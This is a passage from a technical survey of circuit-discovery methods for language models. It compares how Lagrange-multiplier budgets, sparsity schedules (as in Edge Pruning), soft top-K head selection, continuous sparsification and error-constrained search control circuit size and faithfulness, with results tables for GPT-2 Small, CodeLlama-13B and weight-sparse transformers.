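| 20% | 23.0% | 1 | failed: all gates in a layer closed |

They report that the penalised runs stay above 80% density over several orders of magnitude of λ and then drop suddenly below 40%, which is roughly what these rows show. With a single penalty for the whole network, density fell only from 85% to 74% before the runs failed, while runs with a single limit came within 0.7 percentage points of every target. The penalties tested were a factor of ten apart, so a finer grid would have filled some of the gap but required more runs.

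The budget did little harm to performance. With a single 20% limit for the whole network, the final error was 42.9%, compared with about 41% for the lightly penalised networks that kept 85% of their gates.

That last result doesn't carry over to circuits, because Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained the weights along with the gates, so the remaining weights could adjust to compensate when a gate closed. A circuit mask acts on frozen weights, which can't adjust. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a multiplier can steer the number of open gates to a chosen value, since that number depends only on the gates, but they don't show how faithful a circuit of that size will be.

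Frozen weights do remove one of their difficulties. Their loss included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and the penalty on a weight shrank when its gate was likely to be closed. Training therefore reduced the penalty by closing gates, in one case about 60% of them when the target was 30%. They fixed this by blocking the gradient from weight decay to the gates. Circuit researchers don't train the weights, so they don't use weight decay and don't have this problem.

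### Budgets for layers, heads and edges

A budget can also apply to part of a model. Each group g of gates gets its own limit and its own multiplier:

D(C) + Σ λ_g (density_g − k_g)

Gallego-Posada and colleagues ran 48 of these at once on ResNet50, one per layer. Tuning 48 penalty weights by hand would be hopeless.

For circuits, the natural groups are types of component. A researcher could allow at most 20 attention heads and at most 400 edges, and let two multipliers set the penalty weights. This avoids deciding how heavily to penalize an MLP block relative to a neuron, which Haider and colleagues had to settle by scaling. Choosing how many of each type to allow is still a judgement, but it is made in units that a reader can understand.

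Per-layer limits are less attractive than a single limit on the whole network. In the TinyImageNet test, a 20% limit on every layer gave a final error of 47.1%, over four points worse than a 20% limit on the whole network. A single limit lets training allocate the budget where it helps most. Circuits for narrow tasks are probably concentrated in some layers more than others, so equal limits would cut most from the layers the circuit relies on most.

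### Keeping exactly K heads

A Lagrange multiplier pushes the mask towards a target size, whereas *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) fixes the number of heads, K, from the start. It gives each head h a trainable score w_h, adds random noise to the scores, and keeps the K heads with the highest noisy scores. Choosing the top K is a hard decision with no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a soft version.

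1. Add noise from the Gumbel distribution to each score: r_h = w_h + noise. Taking the largest r_h is then the same as drawing a head at random with probability proportional to exp(w_h).
2. Apply a softmax at temperature τ, which turns the noisy scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This is a soft choice of the first head.
3. Add log(1 − g_h) to each head's r_h, where g_h is the number that the head has just received. A head that is nearly chosen gets a very low score and so won't be chosen again.
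4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K soft choices, and add them up to get the gates.

Each round adds exactly 1 to the total, so the gates always sum to K. For example, four heads might have noisy scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, with K = 2.

| Temperature | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature τ turns the soft choice into a hard one. For BERT, a language model with 144 heads, Li and colleagues lowered τ from 1,000 to 10⁻⁸ over 25,000 steps. With K = 12, the chosen heads stopped changing after about 14,000 steps. Without cooling, they kept changing.

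Li and colleagues mainly compared their method with a penalty on heads that Elena Voita and colleagues introduced in 2019, which uses hard concrete gates. The number of heads the penalty kept changed unevenly with λ. It never exceeded 117, however small λ was, and it dropped from 30 to 11 when λ rose from 0.0009 to 0.0014. To compare the methods at equal sizes, Li and colleagues had to add or remove a few heads by hand after the penalised runs, which may have lowered the penalty's accuracy.

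The table gives accuracy on a task where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column shows accuracy after removing the heads ranked lowest by the gradient of the loss.

| Heads kept | Exact K, weights trained too | Penalty, weights trained too | Exact K, frozen weights | Gradient ranking, frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 79.1% | 79.3% |
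| 24 | 81.5% | 81.0% | 70.7% | 47.5% |
| 12 | 79.7% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 73.1% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

Exact K and the penalty perform about equally until fewer than 24 heads remain. The larger gap is between trained and frozen weights. At 12 heads, freezing the weights lowers the same method's score by 23 points, and by 4 heads the frozen version isn't far above guessing. Part of this gap may come from shorter training, since the frozen version had one epoch to learn its scores. The method also replaces a removed head's output with zero, which is a harsh ablation for a model that can't adapt. Still, the frozen columns are the ones that resemble circuit discovery.

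The soft top-K would be awkward to apply to edges. Keeping 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small takes 325 rounds over 32,491 scores, or about 10 million numbers, which is manageable. Keeping the same share in CodeLlama-13B takes 38,728 rounds over 3.87 million scores, or 150 billion numbers, which would fill about 600 gigabytes if training stored them all to compute gradients. Li and colleagues also tested a less demanding variant, which selects exactly the top K scores and passes the gradient back as if no selection had happened. It fixes the size just as exactly but was usually slightly less accurate.

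### Can a budget reach any size?

In theory, a budget can select any circuit on the Pareto frontier, including those that no fixed penalty selects, because each one is the best circuit for some budget. Training may still fail to find that circuit, as the oscillating example shows, and two other problems remain even when training goes well.

A multiplier controls the expected size before rounding, which can differ greatly from the size after rounding. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained the gates of a larger image network with a low learning rate, the gates all stayed at intermediate values, so every gate counted as open in the final network, which missed its target by a wide margin. A higher learning rate pushed the gates to 0 or 1 and closed about 30% of them, as intended. The reported size should therefore be that of the rounded circuit.

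The other problem is that the budget may be wrong. With the three circuits above, a budget of 39 edges gives the 20-edge circuit and a KL of 0.8, while a budget of 40 would lower the KL to 0.1. A budget that is too large can leave unneeded edges in the circuit. If only 40 edges matter and the limit is 400, λ is zero once the circuit fits, so no penalty removes the idle edges and up to 360 of them can stay. An exact budget of 400 is worse, because it forces all 360 to stay.

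Other interpretability methods have this problem too. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train a small network to express the difference between two texts as a few changed concepts, with a limit on the average number of changes. Their proof that the network recovers the right concepts assumes that the limit equals the true average, which they can't observe.

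Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a problem better when nobody knows a clear threshold, which is usually the case in circuit discovery. The stronger reason to use a budget is that two methods or two models are much easier to compare at the same size.

The final λ can help reveal a bad budget. If λ has settled and KL varies smoothly with size, λ is the rate at which KL would fall as the budget grew. A λ of 2 means allowing another 1% of the edges would lower KL by about 0.02, and a λ near zero means the limit is looser than it needs to be. Dual restarts remove this information because they reset λ to zero whenever the circuit fits the budget.

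## Raising the target during training: sparsity schedules

Multipliers overshoot largely because the budget is small while the mask still keeps almost the whole model. A sparsity schedule avoids this by starting with a target that the full model already meets and tightening it during training, so the gap between the mask and its target stays small.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, raises the target sparsity linearly from 0 to a final value. They adapted the method from work on compressing language models.

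### A linear term and a squared term

Let s be the mask's current sparsity and t the current target. Edge Pruning adds to the KL divergence the term

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Its gradient with respect to s is −λ₁ − 2λ₂(t − s). Under gradient descent, the term therefore pushes s up with a force of λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s), and the KL term opposes it.

Suppose removing another 1% of the edges would raise KL by 0.02, a resistance of 2 per unit of sparsity. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 10, the penalty's push toward the target is 20(t − s), which equals the resistance when s is 10 points below t. If the target rises by a point, so does sparsity, and the gap stays the same. Setting λ₂ to 100 cuts the gap to one point but can't close it, because the squared term's push shrinks to zero as the gap closes. The linear term pushes equally hard at any gap, so λ₁ = 2 would hold sparsity exactly at the target.

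Training adjusts both multipliers by gradient ascent, as it does for a budget, so nobody has to guess that value. The gradient for λ₁ is t − s, so λ₁ rises while sparsity is below the target. By the time sparsity catches up, λ₁ is usually larger than it needs to be, and sparsity goes past the target. Bhaskar and colleagues say they include λ₁ to encourage "shooting past" t, because sparsity can otherwise trail the target by a constant amount for the whole run.

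Overshooting a rising target does little harm, because the target soon catches up. Until it does, t − s is negative, so λ₁ falls. The gradient for λ₂ is (t − s)², which is never negative, so λ₂ cannot decrease.

### Masks on nodes as well as edges

With edge masks alone, Edge Pruning had trouble reaching high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues fixed this by adding a second set of masks, one per component, and multiplying the two:

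gate of edge j → i = (edge mask)ⱼᵢ × (node mask)ⱼ

An edge now closes if either its node mask or its edge mask does. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges, because each later head reads its input separately for its query, key and value. One node mask can close all of these edges, which edge masks would have to close individually. Because the two masks are multiplied, a node mask of 0.1 also shrinks the KL gradient on each of its edge masks to a tenth of its size, so the sparsity term closes them faster.

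The paper is inconsistent about whether the sparsity term applies to node masks in GPT-2. The main text applies it only to edge masks, because node masks can only remove more edges. Node masks would then be trained on KL alone, and one would close only when that made the circuit more faithful. However, the appendix lists node targets for GPT-2 that rise along with the edge targets, which would serve no purpose without a node sparsity term. It then describes the node term in the CodeLlama runs as a departure from the main text.

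*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used the authors' own code for indirect object identification with "the separate node-loss term" disabled. The code therefore contains such a term, but this doesn't show whether the term was active in the published GPT-2 runs.

The difference could be large. Suppose the edge masks reach 95% sparsity and the node masks 72%. If the two were independent and every node had the same number of edges, 0.05 × 0.28 = 1.4% of the edges would survive, for a sparsity of 98.6%. Real node and edge masks are surely correlated, so the increase in sparsity would be smaller. Anyone who reproduces these runs should report which setting they used.

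### Settings, and targets above 1

The table gives the schedules for four sets of runs. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The program "xproportion" computes the share of x's so far, and "reverse" reverses a list.

| Run | Steps | Steps while target rises | Final edge target | Node target | Rise in edge target per step (points) |
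|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,000 | 2,500 | up to 1.1 | 0.68 to 0.72 | up to 0.044 |
| Tracr, xproportion | 720 | 640 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.144 |
| Tracr, reverse | 6,000 | 5,900 | 1.02 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 6,000 | 5,500 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.022 |

For GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues used batches of 32 prompts and a learning rate of 0.8 for the masks and the multipliers, or 1 for the single-template version of indirect object identification. They varied the edge target to get circuits of different sizes and mostly kept the node target fixed for each task, at 0.72 for indirect object identification, 0.69 for pronouns and 0.68 for Greater-Than. These values came from a few pilot runs, and the researchers expect a grid search would improve on them.

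An edge target of 1.1 can be useful even though no mask can remove 110% of the edges. Runs usually end slightly below their target, so a target of 0.99 tends to give a circuit somewhat larger than 1% of the model. With t = 1.1, the gap between the target and the actual sparsity is always at least 0.1, so the sparsity term pushes toward sparser masks with a strength of at least λ₁ + 0.2λ₂ until training ends.

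No circuit can satisfy a target above 1, so the target is no longer a constraint in the sense of the previous section, and the multipliers keep growing. The final circuit size depends on how strongly the KL term opposes pruning and on when training stops, so the same target of 1.1 would probably give a smaller circuit after 4,000 steps than after 3,000. Bhaskar and colleagues make this point when they call the target t "only a number". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore reports the number of edges its circuits keep after rounding, rather than the target.

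Circuit size can also be set when the masks are rounded after training. Edge Pruning finds its rounding threshold by binary search, and a user can have the search keep exactly 500 edges instead of the share given by the average mask value. A small adjustment of this kind is harmless. But if training ended with 1,000 edges open, cutting to 500 removes half of the edges that were helping to keep KL low, and no further training follows to compensate.

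### How fast the target moves

Under a linear schedule, most training steps target circuit sizes that are of little interest. If the target rises to 1.1 over 2,500 steps, it increases by 0.00044 per step, or about 14 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges.

| Target sparsity | Edges left | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,246 | 1,136 |
| 90% | 3,249 | 2,045 |
| 95% | 1,625 | 2,159 |
| 98% | 650 | 2,227 |
| 99% | 325 | 2,250 |
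| 100% | 0 | 2,273 |

The sparsity target takes 2,045 steps to reach 90%, then about 114 steps to go from 90% to 95% and about 23 to go from 98% to 99%. Each step removes about 14 edges, which is 0.04% of the circuit at the start and 2.2% when 650 edges are left, about fifty times as large a share.

A short interval gives the gates enough time to close but too little evidence about which ones to close. Adam changes log α by up to about 0.8 per step at this learning rate, so a gate can go from wide open (3) to firmly closed (−4) in about nine steps. But training processes 736 prompts in 23 steps, and which half of the last 650 edges matters more has to be determined from those prompts.

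The mask gets more time than the table implies, because sparsity lags behind the target and the target stays above 1 for the last 727 steps. Most of the fine selection probably happens during those steps. A higher final target also leaves more time for this selection. The target passes 98% with 550 steps left if its final value is 1.0, and with 773 steps left if it is 1.1.

A more direct solution would be to change the shape of the schedule. A logarithmic schedule lowers the logarithm of the density at a constant rate, so every halving of the circuit takes the same number of steps. In a cubic schedule, which is common in ordinary network pruning, the gap between the current and final density is proportional to the cube of the time remaining. The next table compares the linear schedule whose target rises to 1.1 with versions of these two that reach 99% at step 2,500.

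| Schedule | From 100% of edges to 50% | From 10% to 5% | From 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to a target of 1.1 | 1,136 steps | 114 | 23 |
| Logarithmic, to 0.99 | 376 | 376 | 376 |
| Cubic, to 0.99 | 522 | 266 | 540 |

Both alternatives spend far longer on small circuits, but they do so by closing gates early. The logarithmic schedule closes about 60 edges per step at the start, when training has had almost no time to separate useful edges from idle ones. That is fine if most of the early removals are obvious, as they probably are in a task that uses 1% of the model. It is riskier if several edges matter only in combination, because a gate that has closed firmly is rarely open in later draws and so gets little gradient to reopen it. Bhaskar and colleagues report results only for the linear schedule, so their paper doesn't show whether the benefit of more time on small circuits outweighs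 the harm of closing gates early.

Edge Pruning's results on the Tracr program "reverse" give some evidence that a slower schedule helps. Early runs regularised too little or too much, depending on the learning rate of the multipliers. Lengthening training to 6,000 steps fixed this, and Edge Pruning then recovered the known circuit exactly. The target rose at about an eighth of the speed used for the other program. The longer run also allowed a higher learning rate for the multipliers, and the gates had a learning rate of 0.03 where the other program used 1. The result therefore supports slower training in general, but is little evidence about the shape of the schedule. On this tiny model, the longer run still took under five minutes on one GPU.

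For both Tracr programs they held λ₁ at 0 and trained only λ₂, which brings back the lag described above. For "reverse", the lag matters less than it might, because the target of 1.02 leaves a push of at least 0.04λ₂ at every sparsity.

### The CodeLlama-13B run

In 2024, most automated circuit discovery used models about the size of GPT-2 Small. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The model's task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one mask on prompts with a written instruction and another on few-shot prompts, which begin with three solved examples.

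Each run lasted 6,000 steps with one prompt per step, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 200. The loss included a sparsity term for the node masks as well as the edge masks, because pilot runs on a smaller Llama model had reached higher sparsity that way. The multipliers had a learning rate of 0.4, half that of the masks.

The table shows accuracy on the task, and agreement, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer matches the full model's.

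| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| From few-shot prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

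Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit and score well above the 50% expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model handles the two kinds of prompt with largely the same mechanism. However, accuracy on few-shot prompts drops 19 points when only the shared edges are kept, which suggests that a good deal of the mechanism is specific to each kind.

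The instruction circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 points below the model's, but the agreement column shows that the two disagree on 10% of prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit is wrong where the model is right on about 6.4% of prompts. It is right where the model is wrong on about 3.6%, whereas a circuit that reproduced the model's computation would make the same mistakes.

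The schedule was coarse for circuits this small. The sparsity target rose by the equivalent of about 845 edges per step, so the number of edges it allowed fell from 1,464 to zero in less than two steps. The target passed 100% at about step 4,583, and the steady pressure over the remaining 1,400 or so steps must have determined which edges were kept. There were also few prompts for the number of edges to choose from, with 6,000 prompts for 3.87 million edges.

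Each run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with about 45 minutes on a single GPU for GPT-2. Few groups would have enough compute to tune the schedule at that scale. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains masks with a different method on models built to be sparse, runs a separate automated search for the mask-training settings for each combination of model and task. Each search takes 256 runs, in 32 rounds of eight parallel runs. The same number of runs on CodeLlama-13B would take about 287,000 GPU-hours.

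### Hardening the gates instead of raising the target

Continuous sparsification, which Savarese and colleagues proposed in 2020 for pruning network weights, schedules a different quantity. It fixes the price per component and gradually makes the gates harder. Each component has a trainable number a, and its gate is

z = sigmoid(βa)

with no random noise. The temperature β starts low and rises during training. (The name is confusing, because a higher β makes the gates harder, whereas a higher τ made the soft top-K gates softer.) The table shows what happens to four gates whose a stays the same.

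| a | β = 1 | β = 20 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

At β = 1 every gate is about half open, so every component passes a mixture of its real activation and its replacement. By β = 200 most gates are close to 0 or 1, and the final circuit keeps the components whose a is positive. Rounding therefore has less effect than it would on gates left at intermediate values.

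The rising temperature also determines when a gate's value becomes fixed. The gate's slope with respect to a is βz(1 − z). As β rises from 1 to 200, the slope at a = 0.05 falls from 0.25 to 0.009, so that gate is effectively frozen. At exactly a = 0, the slope rises from 0.25 to 50, so a gate there gets a strong push toward 0 or 1. Raising the temperature too fast would freeze gates based on little evidence, and raising a sparsity target too fast carries the same risk.

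Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used this method on a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained to edit strings, for example by copying or reversing them. They masked individual neurons and replaced removed activations with their means. They raised β exponentially after each epoch to a maximum of 100, 200 or 300, which they chose by random search along with λ, the learning rate and the starting value of a. Most tasks used a maximum β of 200 and 500 training epochs. If β started at 1, it rose by about 1.1% per epoch in those runs. Mask training took about 4,700 GPU-hours in total, including the search and failed runs.

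The schedule controls hardness but not circuit size, which still depends on λ. For the copy operation, raising λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² cut the share of neurons kept from 29.8% to 2.2% and raised KL from 0.001 to 4.18. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ the circuit shrank only from 16.2% to 10.5%, while KL rose from 0.015 to 0.687. A researcher who wanted a 5% circuit would have to search for the right λ, as with any fixed penalty.

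Mondorf and colleagues stress that the method is deterministic. They trained five circuits for one operation with different random seeds, and all five were identical, whereas Edge Pruning's circuits overlap only partly across seeds. But Mondorf and colleagues start every gate at the same value and add no noise, so a new seed changes little more than the order of the data. The identical circuits are therefore evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the task has only one good circuit.

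*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies continuous sparsification to the larger Gemma 9B. Its masks act on latents, the units of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active, more interpretable features. With four autoencoders spaced about ten layers apart, one circuit recovered 95% of the model's logit difference using fewer than 20 latents. Circuits from trained masks were also more faithful than those from a gradient-based ranking of the latents on every task tested, though only narrowly on subject-verb agreement.

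The post also describes ten masks trained with different penalty weights. The latents in the smaller circuits were nearly always in the larger ones too. This nesting would help every kind of schedule if it held generally. A rising target passes through large circuits on the way to small ones, so it works best when the best small circuit lies inside the best large one. Otherwise, training may close gates at 90% sparsity that the best circuit at 99% needs. One set of masks over latents is weak evidence that edges behave the same way.

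### Starting from a smaller graph

Since a linear schedule spends most of its steps removing edges that hardly matter, a faster method such as edge attribution patching could remove them first. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. On indirect object identification with 200 training examples, Bhaskar and colleagues found that it took 21 seconds, compared with 2,756 for Edge Pruning. However, when both circuits had 96.6% sparsity, its circuit had a KL divergence of 3.47, compared with 0.25 for Edge Pruning's.

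Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They score all edges by attribution, discard the lowest-scoring ones with a deliberately generous threshold, use the scores to set the starting values of log α, and then run Edge Pruning on the remaining edges with its usual settings. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification at about 94% sparsity.

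| Method | Time | KL | Logit difference | Agreement with the hand-found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | 4 s | not given | 3.13 | 0.698 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.190 | 3.48 | 0.772 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 s | 0.188 | 3.42 | 0.759 |

The hybrid takes 46% less time for nearly the same KL. Such a method risks discarding an edge in the first stage that the second stage would have kept. Attribution scores are rough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a result on another task in which they explained only about 27% of the variance in the effects measured by actual patching. They are especially unreliable for components that matter only in combination. Gu and colleagues give the example of the S-inhibition heads, which stop other heads from copying the wrong name. Attribution alone dropped some of these heads at high sparsity, while the hybrid kept all four.

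The evidence covers one task in one small model from 2019, and Gu and colleagues didn't tune the threshold. Their comparison also stops at 94% sparsity, which leaves about 1,950 edges. A linear schedule shrinks the circuit fastest, relative to its size, at much higher sparsities.

The saving might be larger with a different schedule. If attribution removes 80% of the edges, a target that rises from 0 to 1.1 over 2,500 steps doesn't reach 80% until step 1,818. Starting the target at 80% would let training use all 2,500 steps on the remaining edges.

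## Fixing the faithfulness and minimising the size

A budget fixes the size of a circuit and lets its error vary, so 200 edges may reproduce the model closely on one task and badly on another. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) ran ACDC on ten tasks in GPT-2 Small and, for each, kept the smallest circuit that reached a set level of faithfulness. Choosing a pronoun to match a name took 67 edges, and completing a docstring (the description at the top of a Python function) took 502. A budget of 200 edges would have added 133 unneeded edges to the first circuit and cut about 300 useful ones from the second.

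The reverse approach fixes the error and lets the size vary:

minimise |C| subject to D(C) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest divergence the researcher will accept. The size is now a measurement instead of a choice. If one model needs 50 edges for a task and another needs 800 at the same ε, the first probably does the task in a more compact way. Two circuits found under the same budget can't show this, because the researcher picked their size.

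### A multiplier on the error

The Lagrangian has the same form as before with the two terms swapped:

minimise over masks, maximise over λ ≥ 0: |C|/|E| + λ(D(C) − ε)

The multiplier λ now acts on the error, and its update is λ ← max(0, λ + η(D(C) − ε)). Dividing the whole loss by λ gives D plus 1/λ times the fraction of edges kept, so 1/λ is the weight on circuit size. When the divergence is above the limit ε, λ rises, this weight shrinks and useful edges reopen. When the divergence is below the limit, λ falls and pruning gets stronger. The table shows four updates with invented divergences, a limit of 0.15 and a step size η of 10.

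| Update | KL | Distance from limit | λ before | λ after | Price of size after, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.45 | +0.30 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.31 |

By the third update, pruning has gone too far and λ jumps. If λ then keeps falling at the rate of the fourth update, it needs about five more updates to get back to 0.7. The divergence can exceed a limit of 0.15 by several units but can fall below it by at most 0.15, so λ rises much faster than it falls. A run that ends during the slow fall returns a larger circuit than necessary. Overshoot under a budget instead leaves the circuit too small.

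A mask that begins with the whole model has a divergence D of 0, which is within the limit ε. If λ also begins at 0, the loss contains only the size term, so training closes gates regardless of whether they matter until D exceeds ε. Starting λ well above 0 avoids this.

Models that learn a task and a sparse structure together fit the task first and then prune. *SPARTAN* (2024) trains a transformer to predict how a simulated environment changes, and starts to prune connections only once the prediction error is below its target. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a similar scheme and describes the switch as hard to optimise, because by then the attention patterns are so peaked that little gradient gets through. It adds a small penalty on large attention scores to keep them adjustable.

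The best evidence that a multiplier can hold a loss at its limit comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They continued to train two language models while penalising the number of connections between tokens. They set the limit at 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original prediction loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit with less than half a percent of their attention connections active. But the weights were training too, as in the image-classifier experiments, so this doesn't show how small a circuit in a frozen model can be.

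A multiplier on the error can miss the right circuit, just as a fixed penalty weight can. Take the three candidate circuits from earlier, with 10, 20 and 40 edges and divergences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. If the limit is 0.8, the right choice is the 20-edge circuit. Counting size in edges and leaving out the constant, the losses are 10 + λ, 20 + 0.8λ and 40 + 0.1λ. No λ selects the 20-edge circuit, because it beats the 10-edge circuit only if λ is above 50 and the 40-edge circuit only if λ is below about 29.

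A one-sided penalty fixes this. With size + λ · max(0, D − ε), the losses are 10 + 0.2λ, 20 and 40, so the 20-edge circuit has the lowest loss for any λ above 50. Once a circuit is within the limit, extra faithfulness doesn't lower the loss. Khadka uses a penalty of this type in the reward for a program that learns to delete edges in batches. The penalty suits gradient descent less well, because the error term has no slope inside the limit and the gradient again doesn't distinguish useful edges from idle ones.

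### Twenty Python tasks at a loss of 0.15

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), hold the quality fixed without a multiplier. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, in one case all but about one in a thousand, and tested whether these models have smaller circuits than ordinary dense ones. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

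For each task they look for the smallest circuit with a cross-entropy loss of 0.15. The loss on a prompt is −log p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. A circuit that gives each of the two continuations 50% therefore has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives the right answer 86% on every prompt has a loss of 0.15. The average can hide errors, because a circuit that gives the right answer 95% on nine prompts in ten and 35% on the tenth also has a loss of 0.15.

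The masks act on single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these nodes, and measure a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the non-zero weights between its nodes. The method has five steps.

1. Give each node a trainable number between −1 and 1. The node stays if its number is positive. Otherwise its mean activation over the pretraining data takes its place.
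2. Run the model with these all-or-nothing gates. A step function has no useful slope, so in the backward pass use the slope of a sigmoid instead (a surrogate gradient).
3. Train the numbers to minimise the task loss plus a fixed price per node.
4. After training, search by repeated halving for the number of nodes, k, at which the loss is exactly 0.15.
5. Fit one scale and one shift to the circuit's final logits, to correct its confidence.

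Each gate is always either open or closed, so the circuit in training is always a real circuit. The surrogate slope is nearly uniform. At the temperature where tuning starts, it is 0.25 for a node on the border between open and closed and 0.20 for one at either end of the range. A closed node can therefore easily reopen, whereas a hard concrete gate that has closed firmly gets almost no gradient.

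Step 3 uses an ordinary penalty weight, λ, and the target loss is applied only at step 4. They report that the k found at step 4 sometimes differs substantially from the k at the end of training. In such cases, step 4 adds or removes many nodes without any further training. Setting a target loss also doesn't remove the need to search for λ. Their 256-run tuning still has to find it, and the early rounds give poor results.

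Step 5 makes the target easier to reach. Suppose a circuit always prefers the right answer, but by a logit margin of only 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. Multiplying its logits by 4 raises the margin to 2 and cuts the loss to 0.13 without changing its answers. They say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

The target measures how well the circuit does the task, so a circuit could meet it without being faithful, by disagreeing with the full model or even outperforming it. Mean ablation partly guards against circuits that leave out necessary steps. In the set-or-string task, the variable's name is the same in both prompts of a pair, so replacing activations with those from the paired prompt never disturbs the part of the model that copies the name. In early experiments, this paired-prompt ablation gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

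For their main result, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on general Python code. They varied the target loss, found the smallest circuit for each model at each target, and averaged over the tasks. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss. Other researchers have since re-examined this result. Trained masks also found much smaller circuits than an attribution ranking did at every target. The smallest circuits can be read in full, such as the one that closes strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Reaching that point took a researcher about a day per circuit, partly because the pruning leaves a few nodes with almost no effect.

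Draye and colleagues compared their sparse models with the originals similarly, by counting the parts needed to explain 90% of the logit difference. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, depending on the task. But they tried both zero and mean ablation for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the sparse and original models in a comparison may have been ablated differently.

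### Ten tasks at a faithfulness of 0.9

Khadka compares search methods instead of models. The score is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge ablated, so f is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the empty circuit. ACDC ran at three thresholds, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and the smallest circuit with f of at least 0.9 counted as its result. The second method keeps the edges with the highest attribution scores. The third is a policy that reinforcement learning trained on twelve variants of three tasks and then tuned briefly on each of the other seven. Each cell gives the number of edges, with f in brackets.

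| Task | ACDC | Attribution ranking | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Acronym | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (0.90, just short) | 290 (0.92) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
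| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89, short) |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72, short) | 3,000 (0.89, short) | 650 (0.89, short) |

ACDC finds smaller circuits than the policy on all nine tasks where it reaches 0.9, and the attribution ranking finds a smaller circuit than ACDC only on acronyms, by three edges. ACDC needs 3,400 to 20,000 model runs per task, while the policy needs about 2,500 once it is trained.

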